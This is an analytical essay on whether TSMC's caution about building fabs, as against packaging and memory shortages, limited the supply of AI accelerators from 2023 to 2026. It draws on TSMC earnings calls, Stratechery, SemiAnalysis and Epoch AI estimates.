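# Whether foundry expansion caution has constrained the supply of AI compute

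## How an AI accelerator is made and what it means for one input to be the limit

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. These companies hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture their chips. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chipmaking at about 90%.

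Since 2023, buyers have wanted more accelerators than they could get. One explanation is that TSMC expanded too slowly for fear of owning idle factories if the AI boom faded. Sceptics answer that something else was scarce for most of that time, such as packaging, memory, chipmaking tools, construction time or electric power. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what it means for one input among several to be "the" limit.

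### From wafer to running server

Production begins with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. TSMC builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer in a fab (a chip factory), and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual chips. One wafer gives only dozens of usable accelerator dies, because the dies are large and many have defects. Epoch AI estimates that 50% to 85% of dies on advanced processes typically pass their tests. The share is lower for larger dies.

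TSMC sells successive generations of its manufacturing process, called nodes, under the names N5, N3 and N2, from older to newer. They are also called 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre, though the numbers no longer match any dimension on the chip. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. N4 is a refinement of N5 and belongs to the N5 family. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made on versions of N4. Accelerators have been moving to N3, which AMD's MI350 and the seventh generation of Google's TPU use. N2 entered high-volume production at the end of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC keeps using older nodes after introducing a new one. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that N2 accounted for 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, N3 for 33% and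 the N5 family for 28%.

The dies from these wafers are logic dies, which do the computing. They need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so an accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the logic. HBM comes from memory makers such as SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), mounts both on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and then mounts the interposer on a base. Packaging can't start until the memory is available. When a package fails, the logic and memory already attached to it are scrapped too. These losses are now small. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the success rate above 98%.

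These losses enter the sum that converts wafers into accelerators. In Epoch AI's model:

accelerators per wafer = (dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator) × die yield × packaging yield

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. If a wafer holds 60 dies, each accelerator uses two, and 70% of dies and 98% of packages are good, then one wafer yields 30 × 0.70 × 0.98, or about 20.6 accelerators. Making 300,000 accelerators would therefore take about 14,600 wafers.

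A packaged accelerator still has to go onto a circuit board, into a server, and into a rack with networking and cooling. Shortages of small parts can delay these steps. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom, which works with Google on the TPU, had named optical components and circuit boards as limits. The racks then need a data centre with enough electricity. Other shortages limit how many accelerators are made, whereas a power shortage leaves finished ones unused, so it can hold down the amount of AI compute in operation while shipments keep rising. Export rules can also leave finished accelerators unused. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the sales had approval.

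Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. Its fuller methodology uses 10 weeks for logic because it counts a wafer on the day TSMC completes it. Testing and cutting then take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. The 16-week figure presumably includes some of the time a wafer spends in the fab. By either figure, accelerators that ship in December contain logic made in late summer or early autumn, so a quarter's sales are evidence about capacity in an earlier quarter.

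Adding foundry capacity takes years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring to full output. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by January 2026, planned to install tools there during the year, and expected volume production in the second half of 2027. Wei also said in January that the $52–56 billion TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 was for capacity in 2028 and 2029, and would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

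Announcements can make the lag look shorter than it is. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported that in October 2026 TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, but work or planning may have begun earlier.

Packaging lines can grow much faster than fabs. In the summer of 2026, makers of packaging equipment were quoting lead times of at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The tools also need floor space, so adding capacity takes at least nine months. This difference in speed is one reason an input that is scarce one year may be plentiful two years later.

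### The smallest input sets the output

An accelerator needs all of its inputs in fixed proportions. Spare memory cannot stand in for a missing logic die. Output therefore equals the smallest of the amounts that each input allows:

output = min(wafers, memory, packaging, …)

with every input measured in the number of accelerators it could support. The input that sets the minimum is the binding constraint: a little more of it raises output, while a little more of anything else does not.

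Suppose that in one year there are enough wafers for 300,000 accelerators, enough memory for 250,000 and enough packaging capacity for 200,000. The table shows, in thousands of accelerators, what happens as suppliers expand.

| Situation | Wafers | Memory | Packaging | Output | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 250 | 200 | 200 | Packaging |
| 10% more wafers | 330 | 250 | 200 | 200 | Packaging |
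| 10% more packaging instead | 300 | 250 | 220 | 220 | Packaging |
| Packaging grows to 320 | 300 | 250 | 320 | 250 | Memory |
| Memory then grows to 320 | 300 | 320 | 320 | 300 | Wafers |

The extra wafers in the second row add no accelerators. Expanding packaging capacity from 200,000 to 320,000 adds only 50,000 accelerators, because memory limits output to 250,000 and the other 70,000 units of new packaging capacity go unused. Once memory has grown as well, wafers become the limit, although wafer supply is the same as in the first row. A claim that wafers were the bottleneck therefore applies only to a particular date.

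The limiting input can also change without any supplier expanding or cutting back, because accelerator designs change. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, and its successor, the B300, has 288. Enough memory for 250,000 B200s is therefore enough for only about 167,000 B300s. In the first row of the table, switching to the B300 would by itself make memory the limiting input and cut output by a sixth.

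An input can be in short supply without being the binding constraint, and industry reports often blur the two. Suppose customers in the example want 400,000 accelerators. Demand could then exceed the supply of wafers, memory and packaging, even though only packaging would be holding output at 200,000. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply in September 2026. That establishes strong demand for each of them, but not which one would have had to expand for a buyer to get another accelerator.

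### Wafers can move, and the inputs are not independent

The wafer figure that the simple rule treats as fixed is in practice an allocation, the part of a larger pool that the foundry assigns to accelerators. High-end phones and server processors use the same leading-edge nodes. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described working with customers to divide wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips, and Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had recently obtained more N3 capacity. A wafer limit is therefore seldom absolute. If an accelerator maker will pay more than a phone maker for the same wafer, the foundry can make more accelerators and fewer phone chips without building new capacity.

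Accelerators already use most of the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so much less can be diverted from other products than in leading-edge logic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of HBM by value in 2025, compared with about 12% of leading-edge logic.

Still, TSMC does not simply sell wafers to the highest bidder. It calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei said in July 2026 that the company does not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, since its customers could not survive it. In April he said that TSMC does not play favourites when capacity is tight. A foundry that holds prices below what the most eager buyers would pay has to ration wafers, so some stay with customers who value them less.

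Chip designs also limit which production lines a customer can use. A chip designed for N3 cannot be made on an N5 line without a redesign, and Wei says customers need two or three years to make full use of a new technology. TSMC has been converting N5 tools to N3, but each conversion reduces capacity for the N5 family, which is still used to make accelerators.

The other complication is that one company, TSMC, plans several of the inputs together. It makes the wafers and runs most of the CoWoS lines, so it has a reason to size the lines to the wafers it expects to process. It also shifts money between the two. When asked in July why TSMC does not publish a separate packaging budget, Wei said the company needs the flexibility to buy tools wherever a bottleneck appears, sometimes in the fabs and sometimes in packaging.

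A packaging shortage can be hard to interpret. Suppose TSMC forecasts demand for 200,000 accelerators, builds enough packaging capacity for them, and then receives orders for 400,000. A higher forecast would have led it to build more wafer capacity as well as more packaging. Observers who see the packaging shortage may miss this and conclude that wafers, and TSMC's caution about fabs, had nothing to do with it. The fair comparison is between all the capacity TSMC built and all it would have built with a bolder forecast, which is a larger change than adding wafers while packaging stays the same.

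Other parts of the supply chain also depend on each other. The N3 node is also used to make base dies for HBM, the logic layer underneath the memory stack, so making more memory requires some leading-edge wafers. TSMC also checks data-centre construction, power supply and its customers' finances when it plans capacity, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reported from the October 2026 earnings call. If chip supply turns out to match data-centre capacity, that may be because TSMC planned its output to fit.

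### What foundry caution is and how to test its effect

Foundry caution means a foundry's choice not to build capacity that it could have built and that customers were asking for, because demand might not last. This excludes delays caused by late permits or machines, and fabs that nobody had asked for when the foundry had to decide. It also excludes holding back capacity to push prices up, which is a use of market power.

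TSMC worries about overbuilding. Wei told analysts in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for the company. In July he explained that he does not simply add up his customers' forecasts because each may be honest and the total still wrong. If three designers each expect to win half of a market, together they will ask for one and a half times the chips the market needs. Some of what looks like refused demand is therefore double counting, and a foundry that discounts its customers' forecasts is not necessarily turning away real orders.

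Other choices are hard to classify, such as TSMC's past practice of adding no capacity to a node once the node had reached its planned size. TSMC set that practice aside in 2026 to build more N3 fabs. Stopping at the planned size protects against idle capacity on an ageing process, but it also frees money and engineers for the next node, which a company might want even if it didn't fear a slump.

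Remarks like Wei's are evidence of a motive. Whether the motive cost the world any accelerators is a further matter, and caution reduced supply only if all of the following hold:

- Foundry capacity was the binding constraint at the time.
- TSMC could physically have built more by then, given the tools, cleanrooms (the controlled factory space where the tools stand), staff and years available.
- Memory, servers, power and everything else outside the foundry would have kept up.

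"Foundry capacity" here includes TSMC's packaging as well as its wafer production. If packaging was the limit, that is evidence against a wafer shortage, but TSMC's caution could still have constrained supply, because TSMC decided how much packaging capacity to build.

The size of the effect follows from the smallest-input rule. Let F be the foundry's actual capacity, F* the capacity it could have reached without caution, and R the smallest amount that any input outside the foundry would have allowed. Then

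accelerators lost to caution = min(F*, R) − min(F, R)

In the example, F is 200,000, because packaging is the smaller of the foundry's two inputs, and R is 250,000, set by memory. If TSMC could have expanded both wafers and packaging to 300,000 by being less cautious, its caution reduced output by 50,000 accelerators, and half of the extra capacity would have gone unused. If TSMC was cautious only about wafers and could not have expanded packaging any sooner, F* is still 200,000 and the loss is zero. R is uncertain, because memory makers might have expanded faster if they had seen TSMC expanding.

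A new fab takes two to three years to build, so a company would have had to decide to start one in 2021 or 2022 to ease a wafer shortage in 2024, and earlier still if the fab had to be at full output by then. That is before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the surge of orders that followed. The decision to expand packaging could have come much later, perhaps as late as 2023 if equipment lead times then were similar to those in 2026. The same company could therefore have had a good chance of preventing a packaging shortage but no realistic chance of preventing a wafer shortage.

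Whether TSMC's caution was reasonable depends on what the company knew when it set each budget and what an idle fab would have cost it. That is a separate question from whether the caution limited supply. A decision that was sound on the evidence of 2022 could still have left buyers short of accelerators in 2024. If a shortage of memory would have limited output anyway, even a bad decision could have done no harm.

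## The case that TSMC's caution held back AI compute

Ben Thompson made the case in *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology business newsletter, Stratechery, in January 2026. He called TSMC a brake on the AI build-out, but argued that the company had behaved rationally and left its customers to bear the cost.

Thompson notes that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) all told investors in late 2025 that they could use or sell more computing capacity than they had. TSMC had sharply raised its capital expenditure (capex, the money it spends on fabs and the tools inside them) in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, and then held it roughly flat. It even cut capex in 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT, while the hyperscalers were raising theirs steeply. Because a fab takes years to build, Thompson attributes the shortage of early 2026 to this flat spending.

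Thompson argues that the cost of this restraint falls mostly on other companies. TSMC is left with idle fabs if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, it misses some sales and the hyperscalers lose revenue from AI services they can't run. He describes this as TSMC offloading its risk onto them. The loss is easy to overlook because no hyperscaler will go bankrupt for lack of chips, but he thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

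Thompson doesn't expect pleading with TSMC to help, because the hyperscalers would be asking it to take on a risk it has already declined. He thinks TSMC would invest more only if it feared losing business to a rival, in practice Samsung or Intel, whose own fabs would also add to supply. Both are short of customers, because moving a design to another foundry takes years and a failed chip costs far more than a cheaper wafer saves. Thompson still wants the hyperscalers to accept the risk of using them.

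*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published two months later by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, made a similar case. It said that AI demand had caught TSMC "flat-footed" and that the company's capex passed its earlier peak only in 2025. But it blamed wafers for a shorter period than Thompson does. In its account, packaging and data-centre power were among the constraints in the years after ChatGPT, and the wafer shortage became acute in 2026, when most of the main accelerator families were moving to N3 at once.

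The two accounts also differ on motive. Thompson thinks TSMC saw the boom but didn't believe in it, whereas SemiAnalysis describes a company that realised late how much its customers wanted. Only Thompson's version counts as foundry caution, though both would have produced the same flat capex.

### TSMC's capex from 2021 to 2026

TSMC's annual results confirm the dip after 2022.

| Year | Capex ($bn) | Revenue ($bn) | Capex as a share of revenue |
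|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 57 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36 | 76 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 30 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 41 | 122 | 33% |
| 2026, January guidance | 52–56 | about 159 | 33–35% |
| 2026, October guidance | 60–64 | about 176 | 34–36% |

The percentages are calculated from unrounded figures. The yearly capex figures agree with the totals TSMC gave in January 2026: $101 billion for 2023 to 2025 and $167 billion for 2021 to 2025. Revenue for 2026 is an estimate based on TSMC's growth forecasts, which were close to 30% in January and 44% in October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC left its capex budget unchanged when it raised the forecast in October.

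TSMC's capex fell by 16% in 2023, when its revenue also fell because phone and computer makers were buying fewer chips. Capex fell by another 2% in 2024, even though revenue grew by 30%.

The most striking evidence for Thompson's side is in the last column. TSMC spent about half its revenue on expansion in 2021 and 2022, but only a third in 2024. The 2026 budget is twice that of 2024 in dollars but hardly larger as a share of revenue.

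But part of that fall comes from higher prices. Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated on the January 2026 call that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by about 20% a year for two years, partly because customers were moving to more expensive nodes. At 2023 wafer prices, TSMC's 2025 revenue would have been about $85 billion, and capex would have been 48% of it. The falling share is therefore a better measure of how much of its revenue TSMC was willing to risk than of how fast its capacity was growing.

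TSMC's managers have defended the pattern as good practice. On the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst pointed out that revenue had grown by 50% since its 2022 peak and capex by only about 10%. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied that revenue should grow faster than capex if TSMC does its job right, and that capex was unlikely to jump suddenly in any one year. On the same call, Wei called the AI demand figures "insane" and said that his customers' customers were asking TSMC for capacity directly.

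This is fairly good evidence of caution in the strict sense, since customers were asking for capacity and TSMC meant to let its spending trail its sales. But the exchange was in October 2025, too late for a new fab to affect output in 2026. Caution could explain the 2026 shortage only if TSMC was declining similar requests in 2023 and 2024, and Thompson quotes no such requests from those years.

### What Wei said in January 2026

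Thompson relies heavily on Wei's own words. On TSMC's January 2026 call, an analyst asked whether the company considered data-centre electricity in its planning. Wei replied that a cloud company had told him it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier, that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck, and that he should ignore everything else until he had dealt with that. Wei added that he had looked into turbines, racks and cooling and found no problem so far. Later in the call, he said himself that TSMC's wafer supply was the bottleneck and that power was "not yet" one.

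Wei's remark about being very nervous came from the same call. He had spent three or four months checking with the cloud companies that their demand was real, and was satisfied that AI was helping their businesses and that they could pay. When an analyst asked whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, he said he did not know.

The new budget would add supply mainly in 2028 and 2029, so TSMC planned to look for extra output from its existing fabs until then. If the same lag of two to three years applied earlier, TSMC would have had to spend money in 2023 and 2024, when it cut capex, to supply the wafers missing in 2026. This timing fits Thompson's account of 2026 but not the shortages of 2023 and 2024, which go back to budgets from before ChatGPT, when TSMC was spending its largest share of revenue on expansion.

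Wei's testimony may be biased. A cloud company that wants more chips has a reason to tell its supplier that chips are all it lacks, and Wei had a reason to assure investors that his chips would not sit unused. But he also had something to lose by calling his own company the bottleneck, because that could encourage customers to try Samsung or Intel.

His later remarks also point to TSMC as a constraint, but they are less clear-cut than his January statement because they don't single out wafers. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June he told reporters TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" and that supply was a little tight. In July he said on TSMC's earnings call that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

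The hyperscalers' statements are weaker evidence because none of the executives Thompson quotes said that chips were what they lacked. Google's finance chief, for instance, spoke of speeding up both server deployment and data-centre construction. The remarks show a shortage of computing capacity, which a lack of buildings or power could also have caused.

### What an idle fab costs

Thompson accepts that a foundry has unusually good reasons to be careful. Most of the cost of running a new fab is depreciation, which spreads the equipment's purchase price over its expected life and stays the same however few wafers the fab makes. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported an analyst's estimate that the N3 tools, which went into use in 2022, would be fully depreciated by 2027.

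A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion, can make 600,000 wafers a year and sells them for $18,000 each. Depreciation over five years comes to $4 billion a year. Staff, power and upkeep cost another $1 billion a year whatever the output, and materials cost $3,000 a wafer. The table compares a year at 95% utilisation (the share of capacity in use) with a year at 60%, in billions of dollars.

| | 95% utilisation | 60% utilisation | 60%, with prices 10% lower |
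|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold | 570,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Revenue | 10.26 | 6.48 | 5.83 |
| Materials | 1.71 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Staff, power and upkeep | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Depreciation | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Profit | 3.55 | 0.40 | −0.25 |

When utilisation drops from 95% to 60%, sales fall by 37% but profit falls by 89%, because $5 billion of the annual cost doesn't change. The average cost of a wafer rises from about $11,800 to $16,900. A foundry with empty lines may also have to cut its prices, and in this example a 10% cut would turn the small profit into a loss.

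In cash terms, which exclude depreciation, the owner recovers the fab's $20 billion cost in under three years at 95% utilisation. At 60%, this takes about four and a half years, or more than five with the lower prices. A slump in AI would also leave many of TSMC's fabs underused at once, so one bad forecast could delay payback on several of them.

Most of the gain from building enough capacity would go to the chip designer and the cloud company, while TSMC would bear most of the loss from an idle fab. In the earlier example, one wafer yielded about 20.6 accelerators. At $18,000 a wafer, TSMC's wafer revenue is roughly $870 per accelerator, or about 3% of the price if the accelerator sells for $30,000. TSMC's reluctance to raise prices sharply in a shortage further limits its share of the gain. A foundry that charged what the keenest buyers would pay would keep more of the gain and so have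 more reason to build.

Investors add to the pressure. When TSMC raised its 2026 capex budget in July, the increase weighed on market sentiment even though revenue and profit had beaten forecasts, according to *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026). Huang had told analysts in January that high utilisation was one of the main reasons for TSMC's profitability, and he credited it partly to the company's "disciplined approach" to planning capacity.

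The example may overstate the danger, because it assumes that weak demand lasts. Customers now use TSMC's nodes for longer than they used to. A UBS analyst said in January that a node's revenue once peaked in its second or third year of production but can now still be very high in its fourth or fifth, and Wei agreed that successive waves of customers were keeping demand up. TSMC can also shift some capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 nodes. A fab that stood partly empty for a year or two and then filled up would still pay off, especially after depreciation ended. In the example, annual profit at 95% utilisation would then rise to $7.55 billion, or 74% of sales.

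### Why capex is a poor guide to wafers

The weakest step in Thompson's argument is the comparison between TSMC's capex and the hyperscalers'. Wafers are a small part of hyperscaler capex, which also pays for land, buildings, power equipment, cooling, networking, memory and the profit margins of chip designers such as Nvidia. On the October 2025 call, a Goldman Sachs analyst put that year's AI infrastructure spending at about $600 billion. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion, which is less than 4% of the analyst's figure. Wei said on the same call that customers put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, but TSMC would not disclose how much of that was spent on its wafers.

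Because that share is so small, the hyperscalers' spending can rise quickly without much change in the number of wafers they need. If spending on accelerators triples while the price of each doubles, the number bought rises by only half. Companies also buy land and power equipment years before they install chips. Faster growth in hyperscaler capex than in TSMC's therefore doesn't mean that TSMC is falling behind by the same amount.

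Accelerator output also grew despite flat capex. By TSMC's own rough percentages, its revenue from AI accelerators rose around 60%, from about $13–14 billion in 2024 to about $22 billion in 2025. Some of that increase came from higher prices, but it followed two years of lower capex. TSMC could still increase output because accelerators used only a small part of its leading-edge capacity, which left room to give them more. Newer designs also do more computing with each wafer, which Wei cited in October 2025 to explain how AI use could grow much faster than TSMC's AI revenue.

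The annual totals also don't show which nodes the money went to. In 2025 about 70% of the budget was for advanced processes, and the rest was for specialty chips and for packaging, testing and mask-making. Much of that 70% must have gone to preparing N2, which most accelerators do not yet use. As late as October 2025, Wei said TSMC would use its new buildings for N2 and increase N3 output by adjusting existing capacity. A larger budget in 2023 or 2024 might therefore have bought mostly N2 capacity and done little for accelerators in 2026.

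### What Thompson's side can reply

Thompson's conclusion also has support beyond dollar comparisons. Wei said directly that wafers were the bottleneck, and Chiam and colleagues reached the same view by estimating demand for N3 wafers chip by chip. They also say that TSMC sized its packaging lines with the N3 limit in mind. If so, a packaging shortage in 2026 is partly a result of the earlier decision about fabs.

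Rising costs also support Thompson's argument. TSMC says that adding a given amount of N2 capacity costs substantially more than adding the same amount of N3, and that its newer overseas fabs raise costs further. A flat budget therefore buys less new capacity each year. According to 박, TSMC said in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. That figure includes older nodes, so leading-edge capacity may have grown faster, but total capacity has grown slowly compared with AI demand.

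TSMC also had enough money to nearly double its 2024 capex without borrowing. Its 2025 results imply that it had about NT$870 billion left in 2024 after capex and before dividends, nearly as much as the capex itself. Its forecasts have tended to be low, too. In January 2026 Wei gave analysts a long-term growth projection and added that "we used to be conservative, you know that". TSMC's forecast for 2026 revenue growth then rose from close to 30% to 44% within nine months. A company that underestimates its own sales will probably build too little even if it doesn't fear a slump.

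There is less support for Thompson's claim that only competition would make TSMC invest more. TSMC raised its capex by 37% in 2025, and the midpoint of its current 2026 range is about 50% above the 2025 level, although neither Samsung nor Intel has displaced it as the main maker of accelerators. Morningstar attributes the July increase to the hyperscalers raising their own 2027 budgets. If so, customers' spending can lead TSMC to invest more even without a strong rival. Competition may still have played a part. Wei said in July that TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans capacity, and in October that it had no intention of leaving business to others, according to 张. Chiam and colleagues note that Samsung had by then won some of Tesla's chips.

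Thompson could answer that TSMC is spending about the same share of its revenue as in 2024, so it has become richer but not much more willing to take risks. Even then, there are possible remedies besides competition. A hyperscaler could take on the risk of an idle fab itself, by paying for capacity in advance or promising to pay for wafers even if it turns out not to need them. A wafer makes up only a few per cent of an accelerator's price, so such a guarantee could cost little compared with the revenue that Thompson thinks the hyperscalers are losing.

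## The case that packaging and memory were the limit, not wafers

A promise to pay for idle fabs does not increase the supply of accelerators if the shortage is of something other than wafers. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the shortage was of "our CoWoS capacity", meaning TSMC's advanced packaging, and not of AI chips themselves, as Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC*. TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs. Liu called the problem temporary and expected new packaging lines to relieve it within a year and a half. There is some reason to believe him, because he blamed a process that TSMC controlled when he could have blamed the memory makers.

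Liu blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). That is hard to reconcile with the 80% figure. If demand had tripled and TSMC was still meeting 80% of it, TSMC was packaging 2.4 times as much as customers had wanted before the rise. It may have filled idle lines and added new ones that quickly, but the tripling more likely included orders for later delivery. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023), published the same month, also put the shortfall at over 20%, though its unnamed industry sources may have been repeating Liu.

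Forecasts for the end of the shortage then kept moving later. Earlier in 2023, Wei had forecast relief towards the end of 2024, and Liu's estimate pointed to early 2025. Wei later said 2025 or 2026, according to James's *TSMC CEO predicts chip shortages through 2025*. In April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* forecast only a slight easing by 2027. Wei had said in 2023 that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would double in 2024, and it more than doubled, but demand grew about as fast.

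### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but about 12% of its leading-edge wafers. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

Suppliers don't publish most of the quantities, so Epoch AI inferred them. For wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up because TSMC has about 90% of the market. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from N3. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide. For CoWoS, Epoch AI took analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. It measured HBM in dollars because Micron had publicly estimated the whole market at $18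 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI shifted each supply window back to allow for manufacturing time. It counted wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025, and packaging and memory from about November 2024 to November 2025.

| Input | Lag before shipment | Supply for 2025 accelerators | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 16 weeks | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
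| CoWoS packaging | 8 weeks | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | 8 weeks | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

On the demand side, Epoch AI estimated how many of each accelerator the companies had sold, mostly from their revenue. It added the chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock or in production, then used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to estimate how much of each input all these chips had used.

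Nearly all of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each uncertain number a low, a most likely and a high value, then many times over drew a random value for each and calculated the shares. The published result is the median, with a range that contains 90% of the simulated results. That range reflects only the uncertainty that Epoch AI built into the model, so the true share could lie outside it if the analysts' estimates of CoWoS capacity share a common error.

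Epoch AI lists other weaknesses. Dividing revenue by an average price counts chips poorly in quarters when a company sells two generations at once. Die sizes and yields are partly guesses, and companies don't disclose what is in their inventories. Epoch AI also made no inventory adjustment for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates what they used.

These errors are too small to change the conclusion that accelerators used a low share of leading-edge wafers. The 10-week logic lag in Epoch AI's fuller methodology would raise the supply figure to about 3.6 million wafers and lower the share to about 11%. SemiAnalysis's count of N3 wafers in 2025 is 4% to 12% below Epoch AI's, which would raise the share slightly. Most accelerators still used the N5 family in 2025, so they could not draw on every leading-edge wafer. But even if all of their roughly 400,000 wafers had come from that family,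 they would have used less than a fifth of its output.

The 90% shares are harder to interpret, especially the one for memory. HBM has few uses outside accelerators, so accelerator designers would account for most HBM sales even in a glut. The CoWoS share is better evidence of scarcity because Epoch AI compared use with capacity rather than with sales. If four companies used over 90% of the capacity and smaller customers used some of the rest, little was spare.

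The estimates also help explain why packaging ran short while accelerators used so few of the wafers. The four designers used around 540,000 CoWoS wafers, or about four for every three logic wafers they used. An interposer has to carry the memory stacks as well as the logic dies, so it takes up more area than the logic. But the world's supply of CoWoS wafers was less than a fifth of its supply of leading-edge logic wafers.

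### A small share of wafers does not mean spare wafers

The other 88% of leading-edge wafers went into phones, computers, server processors and other chips. In October 2025 TSMC's managers described capacity for AI chips as very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*.

To double the number of accelerators in 2025, TSMC would have needed about 400,000 more wafers. Taking them from all its other leading-edge customers would have cut those customers' supply by about 14%. Taking them only from other users of the N5 family would have cut that group's supply by about 23%. Phone and computer makers would have resisted, and TSMC says it doesn't favour particular customers. Still, TSMC could have reallocated the wafers without building a new fab. It had little room to do the same with CoWoS packaging, because almost all of that capacity already went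 to accelerators.

Epoch AI's result therefore supports the limited claim that in 2025 TSMC could have eased the wafer constraint on AI chips by giving other customers fewer wafers, if enough packaging and memory had also been available. TSMC had less room to do this as accelerators moved to N3, where Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips of all kinds to take just under 60% of output in 2026.

### Why packaging could grow so fast

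TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI compiled the figures for 2023 to 2025. Later figures are forecasts from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) and, for 2027, from Chen.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | about 130,000 |
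| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 |

If the 2026 forecast is right, capacity will have grown ninefold in three years. More recent estimates for 2026 tend to be higher. Epoch AI's compilation gives 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of the year. In March, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) gave TSMC's target as 125,000. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave a range of 120,000 to 140,000.

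TSMC's own figures show wafer production growing much more slowly than packaging capacity. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. On TSMC's July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled the company's equivalent figure for N3 and N5 combined as 25% a year, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher. Over five years, growth of 80% a year multiplies capacity about 19 times, compared with about three times at 25%.

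Part of the difference comes from the starting points. At the end of 2023 TSMC had capacity for perhaps 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month, while Epoch AI's figures imply it was making about 140,000 N3 and N5 wafers a month in early 2024. An extra 20,000 wafers a month more than doubled CoWoS capacity but would have raised N3 and N5 output by only about a seventh.

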